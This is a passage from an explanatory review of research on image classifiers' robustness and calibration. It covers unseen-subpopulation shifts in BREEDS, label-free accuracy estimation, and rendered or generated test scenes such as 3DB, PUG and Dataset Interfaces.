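ECE = Σ (*n_b* / *n*) × |accuracy in bin *b* − average confidence in bin *b*|,

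where *n_b* is the number of pictures in bin *b* and *n* is the total. Suppose a model has an average confidence of 95% on 60 pictures and gets 80% of them right, and an average confidence of 65% on 40 others and gets 60% right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 points.

On NON-LIVING-26, ResNet-50 gave these results:

| | Seen subpopulations | Unseen subpopulations |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 84.0 | 45.3 |
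| Average confidence (%) | 88.1 | 71.8 |
| ECE (points) | 4.4 | 26.5 |

Accuracy fell by nearly 39 points, but confidence fell by only 16. The ECE on unseen subpopulations equals the difference between confidence and accuracy (71.8 − 45.3 = 26.5), so the network was overconfident at almost every confidence level. The other four networks showed the same pattern, and newer designs were no better calibrated. The vision transformer ViT-B/16 had the worst ECE of the five on this task's unseen subpopulations, at 45.8 points, although it was also by far the least accurate when trained from scratch on so few images.

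If a tenth of the pictures in use came from unseen subpopulations, the ResNet-50 above would have an average confidence of 86.5% and an accuracy of 80.1%. If half did, the figures would be about 80% and 65%. A developer who looked only at the confidence scores would see a modest decline and miss most of the drop in accuracy.

Confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were wrong. On seen subpopulations of NON-LIVING-26, a randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 92% of the time. On unseen subpopulations this fell to 76% (chance is 50%). A rule that sends low-confidence pictures to a person would therefore let many more errors through.

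Models are often overconfident on unfamiliar images, so Su and colleagues tested whether new subpopulations affect confidence differently from poor image quality. They applied the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions to images of seen subpopulations and looked for the severity at which each corruption reduced ResNet-50's accuracy as much as unseen subpopulations did. They could match 11 of the 15 on each BREEDS task. On NON-LIVING-26, corruption lowered confidence by 23.1 points on average, compared with 16.2 for unseen subpopulations. On LIVING-17, the figures were 19.0 and 8.9.

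The model's confidence fell too little on both unseen subpopulations and corrupted pictures, but it gave much less warning of wrong answers on the unseen subpopulations. The difference went the same way on all four datasets Su and colleagues compared. Their conclusion that the model "stays blind" to new kinds within a category is still a little too strong, since its confidence did fall on them.

### Attempts to repair the confidence scores

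The usual fix is temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a number *T* before turning them into probabilities. A *T* above 1 lowers the confidence and leaves the answers unchanged. Su and colleagues chose *T* using held-out pictures of seen subpopulations, as a developer would have to. On NON-LIVING-26, this cut ResNet-50's ECE on unseen subpopulations from 26.5 to 18.7 points, still far above the 1.6 points on seen ones. Vector scaling, a more flexible method, only reduced it to 25.0.

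A larger *T*, fitted with the labels of the unseen subpopulations, lowered their ECE to between 2 and 5 points across the datasets, but it made the model underconfident on familiar pictures, with an ECE of about 10. The correction would therefore have to apply only to pictures of unseen subpopulations, which the program would need some way to detect.

Standard detection scores did not help much with this. Low confidence caught only 12–16% of the unfamiliar pictures on the BREEDS tasks and a larger ImageNet-based test, with a cut-off that wrongly flagged 5% of the familiar ones. Another score, which measures how far a picture's features lie from those of the training classes, did slightly worse than chance, probably because a network trained only to answer "bear" learns to give all bears similar features.

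Su and colleagues tested ImageNet pretraining using the 25 broad categories of Hendrycks and Dietterich, because the unseen subpopulations there, unlike those in BREEDS, are not among the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Pretraining reduced the extra calibration error on unseen subpopulations from 19.2 to 12.8 points. The drop in accuracy hardly changed (28.0 points instead of 30.3), so the improvement came mostly from a larger drop in confidence. The feature-based score also became useful, ranking a picture from an unseen subpopulation as more unusual than one from a seen subpopulation 75% of the time, up from 45%. The study did not include CLIP or similar models, so how well calibrated they are on new subpopulations remains open.

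### How densely the training data cover a category

On iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, accuracy fell by only 7 to 13 points, compared with 29 to 39 on the two BREEDS tasks. The iNaturalist task was to name an organism's order, a broad biological group, and the subpopulations missing from training were species. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.2% to 63.6%, and its ECE rose from 10.3 to 19.3 points.

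The number of training subpopulations is a plausible reason. The iNaturalist networks were trained on 3,427 species in 25 orders, or about 137 per order, while LIVING-17 and NON-LIVING-26 have two training subpopulations per superclass. Half of each order's species were in the training set, so most of the unseen species probably had close relatives in it.

The 25 ImageNet categories show the same pattern within a single dataset. Accuracy fell from 98.7% to 96.0% for "dog", which had 117 training subpopulations, and from 88.3% to 19.3% for "bear", which had two. Dogs may also look more alike than the members of other categories, so Su and colleagues ran a controlled test in which they kept the number of training images per category fixed and raised the number of subpopulations from one to four. Accuracy on unseen subpopulations rose from 26.1% to 45.8%, and the extra calibration error fell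 from 30.6 to 22.6 points.

This is a reason for developers with a fixed labelling budget to collect pictures of more kinds, with fewer of each. It also means that LIVING-17 and NON-LIVING-26 are severe tests, because a model trained on dozens of kinds per category should lose less accuracy on a new kind than models do on these tasks.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

After deployment, a developer often has many new pictures but no labels for them. Several methods are meant to estimate a model's accuracy from the pictures alone, and BREEDS is convenient for checking them because the true labels are available. The simplest method uses the model's average confidence as the estimate. For the ResNet-50 on NON-LIVING-26 above, that would give 71.8%, while the true accuracy is 45.3%.

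Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, propose FRAP, a method that uses CLIP to help estimate a model's error rate on new images. It rescales CLIP's probabilities to resemble those of the model under test, then averages the two sets, giving more weight to whichever is more confident. It scores each image by how well the model's own prediction agrees with this average. FRAP then finds the cut-off below which the share of labelled source images equals the model's known error rate. The share of new images that score below the same cut-off is the estimated error rate.

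The table shows how far the estimates were from the truth on unseen subpopulations, in percentage points, averaged over many trained networks and test sets.

| Method | LIVING-17 | NON-LIVING-26 | ENTITY-13 | ENTITY-30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 22.1 | 19.5 | 19.3 | 19.9 |
| COTT | 7.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| FRAP with CLIP | 5.4 | 6.7 | 5.9 | 5.5 |
| Treating CLIP's answers as correct | 1.8 | 0.9 | 5.2 | 3.2 |

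COTT, an earlier method, uses only the tested model's outputs and does about as well as FRAP. COTT assumes each class is as common in the new pictures as in the training data. BREEDS meets this condition by design, but the pictures a deployed system receives may not. The test sets also included corrupted pictures and images from the remade ImageNet test set, so the errors don't come from unseen subpopulations alone.

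The most accurate method on all four tasks was the crudest, which treats CLIP's labels as correct and counts how often the model's labels differ from them. It works here because CLIP usually labels these subpopulations correctly, and its training data probably included most of them. On FMoW, a collection of satellite images, the same method was off by 41 points, while FRAP was off by 3.4. Wang and colleagues found that a closely related version of CLIP labels only about 18% of those satellite images correctly. A developer would have to label some images of a new kind to know whether CLIP is reliable on them.

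## 3DB from 2021 to 2026: finding failures in rendered 3D scenes

BREEDS uses photographs as they are, so a test on polar bears changes the fur and the surroundings together. In a rendered scene, the user can change one and keep the other. Leclerc and colleagues built 3DB so that a developer can check for a suspected weakness in this way without writing new software each time.

### How a test runs

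The user first collects 3D models of objects that the vision model should recognise, and environments to put them in. Most of the environments are panoramic photographs that record how much light comes from each direction, so the renderer can light the object to match.

Next the user chooses the controls. The software includes more than ten, and users can also write their own. Some controls change the scene before rendering, for example by rotating the object, moving the camera or replacing the surface material. Others apply effects to the finished image, such as the ImageNet-C corruptions.

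A search policy then determines which combinations of settings to render, either by working through a grid or by choosing settings at random. The choice matters because ten controls with five settings each give nearly ten million images for a single object in a single environment.

Blender, a free 3D graphics program, renders each scene, and the model under test classifies the picture. A central program, the orchestrator, lists the scenes and divides them among worker machines, which render them, run the model and send back the results. An image with a complex background took about 15 seconds, so one worker would need about four hours for 1,000 of them. Leclerc and colleagues used enough machines to produce around 100 images a second. Even at that rate, the ten million images would take 27 hours.

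The results appear on a web dashboard. The user can put two controls on the axes of a heat map, fix others at chosen values and average over the rest.

### Backgrounds, textures and angles

Leclerc and colleagues ran all the experiments on one network, a ResNet-18 that classifies 69.8% of ImageNet's validation images correctly. They collected 3D models for 16 ImageNet classes. Some came from YCB, a set of household objects with ready-made 3D models, and they bought and scanned the rest.

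For the background test, the researchers placed the objects in 20 environments at random positions, angles and sizes. Average accuracy was five times higher in a factory yard than on a grey pier. The background affected accuracy much more for the orange and the lemon than for the tennis ball.

They then rendered a coffee mug in all 408 environments they had downloaded. The network did best with skies, fields and mountains, and worst indoors and in cities. The poor indoor results are surprising, because mugs are usually found indoors and Xiao and colleagues had found that classifiers use backgrounds as clues. Leclerc and colleagues think clutter explains the results, since accuracy was lower in environments with more edges. But clutter can't be the only problem, because the network recognised the mug only 13.4% of the time on plain white.

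The orange example shows why it is worth varying two factors at once. The network was generally very accurate at double zoom, but it failed at that zoom in one well-lit mountain environment. Someone who tested zoom only in an ordinary environment, or environments only at another zoom, would have missed this failure.

The researchers repeated the texture study of Geirhos and colleagues by covering eight objects with the skins of seven animals, such as zebra and crocodile. Among pictures that the network had classified correctly with the original surface, the new skins cut accuracy by 90 to 95%. The drop could be due to the strangeness of objects like a mug with crocodile skin, but the wrong labels usually matched the skin, which is better evidence that the network relies more on texture than on shape. The pitcher was an exception, and the network most often labeled it "vase". Leclerc and colleagues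 suggest that vases in the training data have such varied surfaces that the network had to learn their shape.

Accuracy also depended heavily on viewing angle for uneven objects such as a drill, but much less for balls. 3DB can record which point on an object's surface each pixel shows. The researchers used this to colour each part of an object by the network's accuracy when that part was visible. On the mug, accuracy fell when the inside was visible.

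### Testing a guess about coffee

Leclerc and colleagues looked through ImageNet and noticed that coffee mugs in everyday scenes usually contain coffee. They guessed that the network partly relies on the coffee to recognise the mug. To test this, they wrote a control that fills the mug with any mixture of water, milk and coffee, and rendered the mixtures from viewpoints that show the inside.

The network predicted the same label for every liquid at only 20.7% of the viewpoints. It was most likely to predict "coffee mug" when the mug contained coffee. Adding water or milk shifted its predictions towards labels such as "bucket", "cup" and "pill bottle". One researcher went from the guess to these results in less than a day.

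This is strong evidence that the liquid affects the answer, because nothing else in the scene changed. But the 20.7% figure may overstate the effect. A viewpoint counts as unstable if even one mixture changes the answer, so trying more mixtures can only lower the figure. The mug in the control also always contains some liquid, while the drop to be explained was presumably for an empty mug. Comparing an empty mug with a full one would have tested the guess more directly.

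### Rebuilding the scenes in a real room

A failure in a rendered picture may be caused by the rendering. To check for this, Leclerc and colleagues made a 3D copy of a real studio room and rendered objects in it. For each object they chose ten scenes, five that the network got right and five that it got wrong, and rebuilt them by hand in the room. A phone app laid the rendered picture over the camera view so they could line up the object before photographing it. In 85% of cases, the network was right on both the photograph and the rendering or wrong on both.

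If the two results were unrelated, they would agree half the time. Suppose the network is right on a share *q* of the photographs, whatever happened in simulation. Half the scenes were simulated successes, and they agree with the photograph when the network is right. The other half were simulated failures, and they agree when it is wrong. So

agreement = ½ × *q* + ½ × (1 − *q*) = ½,

whatever the value of *q*. At 85%, the simulation was clearly a useful guide to which scenes would cause trouble in that room.

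3DB is better at finding particular weaknesses in a model than at estimating how often it will fail or showing that it has few weaknesses. Suppose 85% of successes in simulation are also successes in the real world, and the same is true of failures. A network that fails in 5% of simulated scenes would then fail in 0.05 × 0.85 + 0.95 × 0.15 = 18.5% of the real ones, and most of those failures would occur in scenes the network had handled correctly in simulation.

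The simulation was less reliable for metallic objects such as the hammer and the drill than for the bowl, the mug and the sandal. Scanners don't capture reflections well, and the researchers had adjusted the surfaces by hand to compensate. Each object had only ten photographs, so one changed result moves its score by ten percentage points, and this pattern is only suggestive.

*Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) describes a similar check on a newer kind of model that answers questions about pictures. The researchers rendered scenes inside a car and rebuilt some of them in a real vehicle, with a doll in place of a baby. They report high agreement across 53 pairs of images and conclude that simulation is reliable enough for early testing.

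### One small network and a difficult mug

Before the main experiments, Leclerc and colleagues rendered each object in an easy pose on a white background. They describe the resulting accuracy as reasonable, but it varied widely. The table compares the accuracy, in per cent, on some of the objects with that on ImageNet photographs of the same class.

| Object | Rendered on white | ImageNet photographs |
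|---|---|---|
| Tennis ball | 100.0 | 68.0 |
| Orange | 98.5 | 72.0 |
| Teapot | 47.8 | 80.0 |
| Bowl | 17.5 | 84.0 |
| Mug | 13.4 | 42.0 |
| Pitcher | 7.9 | 52.0 |

The mug is the only object in the liquid study and in the study of 408 environments, and the network rarely recognised it even under the easiest conditions. Those two studies mostly show what helps or hurts a network that is usually wrong. Nearly every class had just one 3D model, so the results don't show whether the network struggles with mugs in general or only with this one. ResNet-18 is a small network from 2015, and Leclerc and colleagues did not test whether larger models fail in the same scenes.

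The version that Leclerc and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference in 2022 has the same experiments and numbers. Its accuracy table lists only 8 of the 16 objects and leaves out the pitcher and the teapot. They also added a paragraph on limitations, explaining that 3DB needs high-quality 3D models and that a realistic scene may need more than one object in front of a background.

The software is still available but appears to be unmaintained. 3DB's code page offers a starter kit with the 3D models, environments and textures from the experiments. According to a June 2024 record from Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, the code had last changed almost three years earlier, soon after its release.

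### Generating test images from text

Mądry's lab later tried a method that needs no 3D models. In *Dataset Interfaces* (2023), Vendrow, Jain and colleagues made test images with Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from text. A plain description such as "a photo of a plate in the grass" can mislead, because the plates it produces may differ from those in ImageNet. So they created an artificial word for each class, adjusting the numbers that represent the word until the unchanged generator produced pictures like the training photographs of that class. They could then use the word in any description.

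In their main example, an ImageNet classifier was right on only 2% of the pictures of plates in grass generated with the ordinary word "plate", but on 75% of those generated with the artificial word. With the artificial word and no mention of grass, it was right on 90%. The ordinary word had produced almost nothing but empty plates, while ImageNet's plates usually have food on them. When the researchers used the artificial word to generate empty plates, accuracy was 6%. They also photographed a real plate with and without food, on a table and on grass, to confirm that the missing food was the cause.

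This is similar to the case of the mug and its coffee. It also suggests that ImageNet classifiers may have trouble with empty tableware in general, which could explain 3DB's low scores on the bowl and the mug, but neither study tested this.

The text method can produce most things a user can describe, and its pictures look more like photographs than many rendered scenes do. Vendrow and colleagues released test images for 23 shifts in background, weather, lighting, style and other properties. Models with higher accuracy on ordinary generated images also did better on new backgrounds, but this advantage carried over less to new lighting.

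Stable Diffusion gives less exact control than 3DB, which can render the same plate twice and change only the grass. Stable Diffusion produces a new plate each time. It also makes mistakes, so Vendrow and colleagues used CLIP to discard pictures that didn't seem to show the right object in the right setting. About 60% of the "in the water" pictures passed this filter, compared with 93% when the description asked for no change. To pass, a picture had to resemble its class more closely than the bottom fifth of real ImageNet photographs do. The filter therefore probably also removes correct pictures that are hard to recognise. Those are the pictures most likely to expose a failure, so the measured drops in accuracy may be too small.

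### Tests built in game engines

*PUG* (2023), from Meta's AI research lab, also uses 3D scenes but renders them in Unreal Engine, software for making video games. Each image takes about a second to render on a graphics processor. One of the datasets contains every combination of 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, 3 sizes, 4 surface textures and 4 camera angles, for a total of 215,040 images. If a model recognises an elephant on a road but not the same elephant from the same angle in a museum, the change of background must be responsible.

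The researchers also used these images for training. A ResNet-50 trained on 50 of the backgrounds was right 80% of the time on the other 14, and one trained on only 30 did much worse. Oddly, accuracy fell when the training images also showed a few of the animals on every background. Perhaps the network learned to associate the extra backgrounds with those few animals.

PUG is less flexible than Dataset Interfaces but gives the user more control. Its images contain exactly what the user asked for, whereas a text-to-image program sometimes omits part of a description. But somebody has to buy or build every object, as with 3DB, and many combinations, such as a penguin with a grass texture, will never occur in practice.

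Newer simulators make it easier to search for failures. *LychSim* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses Unreal Engine, and users can control it with short Python commands or through a language model that can inspect and rearrange the scene. In one demonstration, a search program moved the camera around an object and learned which viewpoints gave the worst results for Segment Anything, a model that outlines objects in pictures.

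*Differentiable Rendering Powered End-to-End Adversarial Attack Evaluation* (Phute, Hull and colleagues, 2025) introduced UNDREAM, which looks for surface patterns that make a model fail. Unreal Engine can't calculate how a small change to a surface would affect the model's error, so UNDREAM passes the scene to a second renderer that can, adjusts the pattern there, puts it back into the Unreal scene and repeats.

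Searches like these can find failures that a grid would miss. But like the random poses of Alcorn and colleagues, they don't show how often those failures would occur in practice.

### Choosing scenes by factorial design

A full grid soon becomes too large, and a search for the worst case gives a one-sided picture. Sarkar (2026), in *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures*, proposes a small, balanced set of scenes, using a method from statistics called factorial design. Five controls with two settings each have 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Sarkar's plan uses eight of them, and every setting appears in four. The next step is to compute a score for each control,

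*F* = (variation in the model's loss between the control's settings) / (variation within each setting).

A large *F* means that the model's error depends on that control.

Sarkar tried this on a small network that classifies simple shapes, after planting two faults in its training data. Each shape always appeared in its own range of horizontal positions, and the images covered only 5 of 40 orientations. The scores revealed both faults, with *F* = 45.9 for orientation and 2.1 for horizontal position. But size and vertical position, which had no planted fault, were also statistically significant, and size scored higher than horizontal position. Sarkar also computed the scores from 5,000 balanced images instead of the eight-scene plan, so the experiment doesn't show that eight scenes would be enough.

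The method tests one control at a time and averages over the others, so it could miss a failure like the orange's. Suppose a network recognises an orange at double zoom 95% of the time in 19 environments and never in a 20th. Its average at that zoom is still about 90%, which doesn't reveal the one bad combination. Sarkar acknowledges that such cases may need a larger design and an analysis of several controls together.

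The eight-scene plan also has a problem with combinations of controls, because it sets the fourth control according to whether the first two match (both high or both low) or differ. Sarkar says the plan keeps the effects of single controls separate, but this is true only if the controls don't interact. If the first two were zoom and background and the fourth was lighting, a failure caused by zoom and background together could look like a problem with lighting.

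Sarkar also used the diagnosis to choose extra training images. Images aimed at the two planted faults raised accuracy from 49.9% to 79.0%, but the same number drawn at random from the full, balanced range raised it to 82.4%. Sarkar treats the random images as an ideal reference, though anyone with a simulator can produce similar ones. This evidence, from very simple pictures, suggests that the diagnosis helps developers understand a failure, but that varying everything at random is a better way to choose training images.
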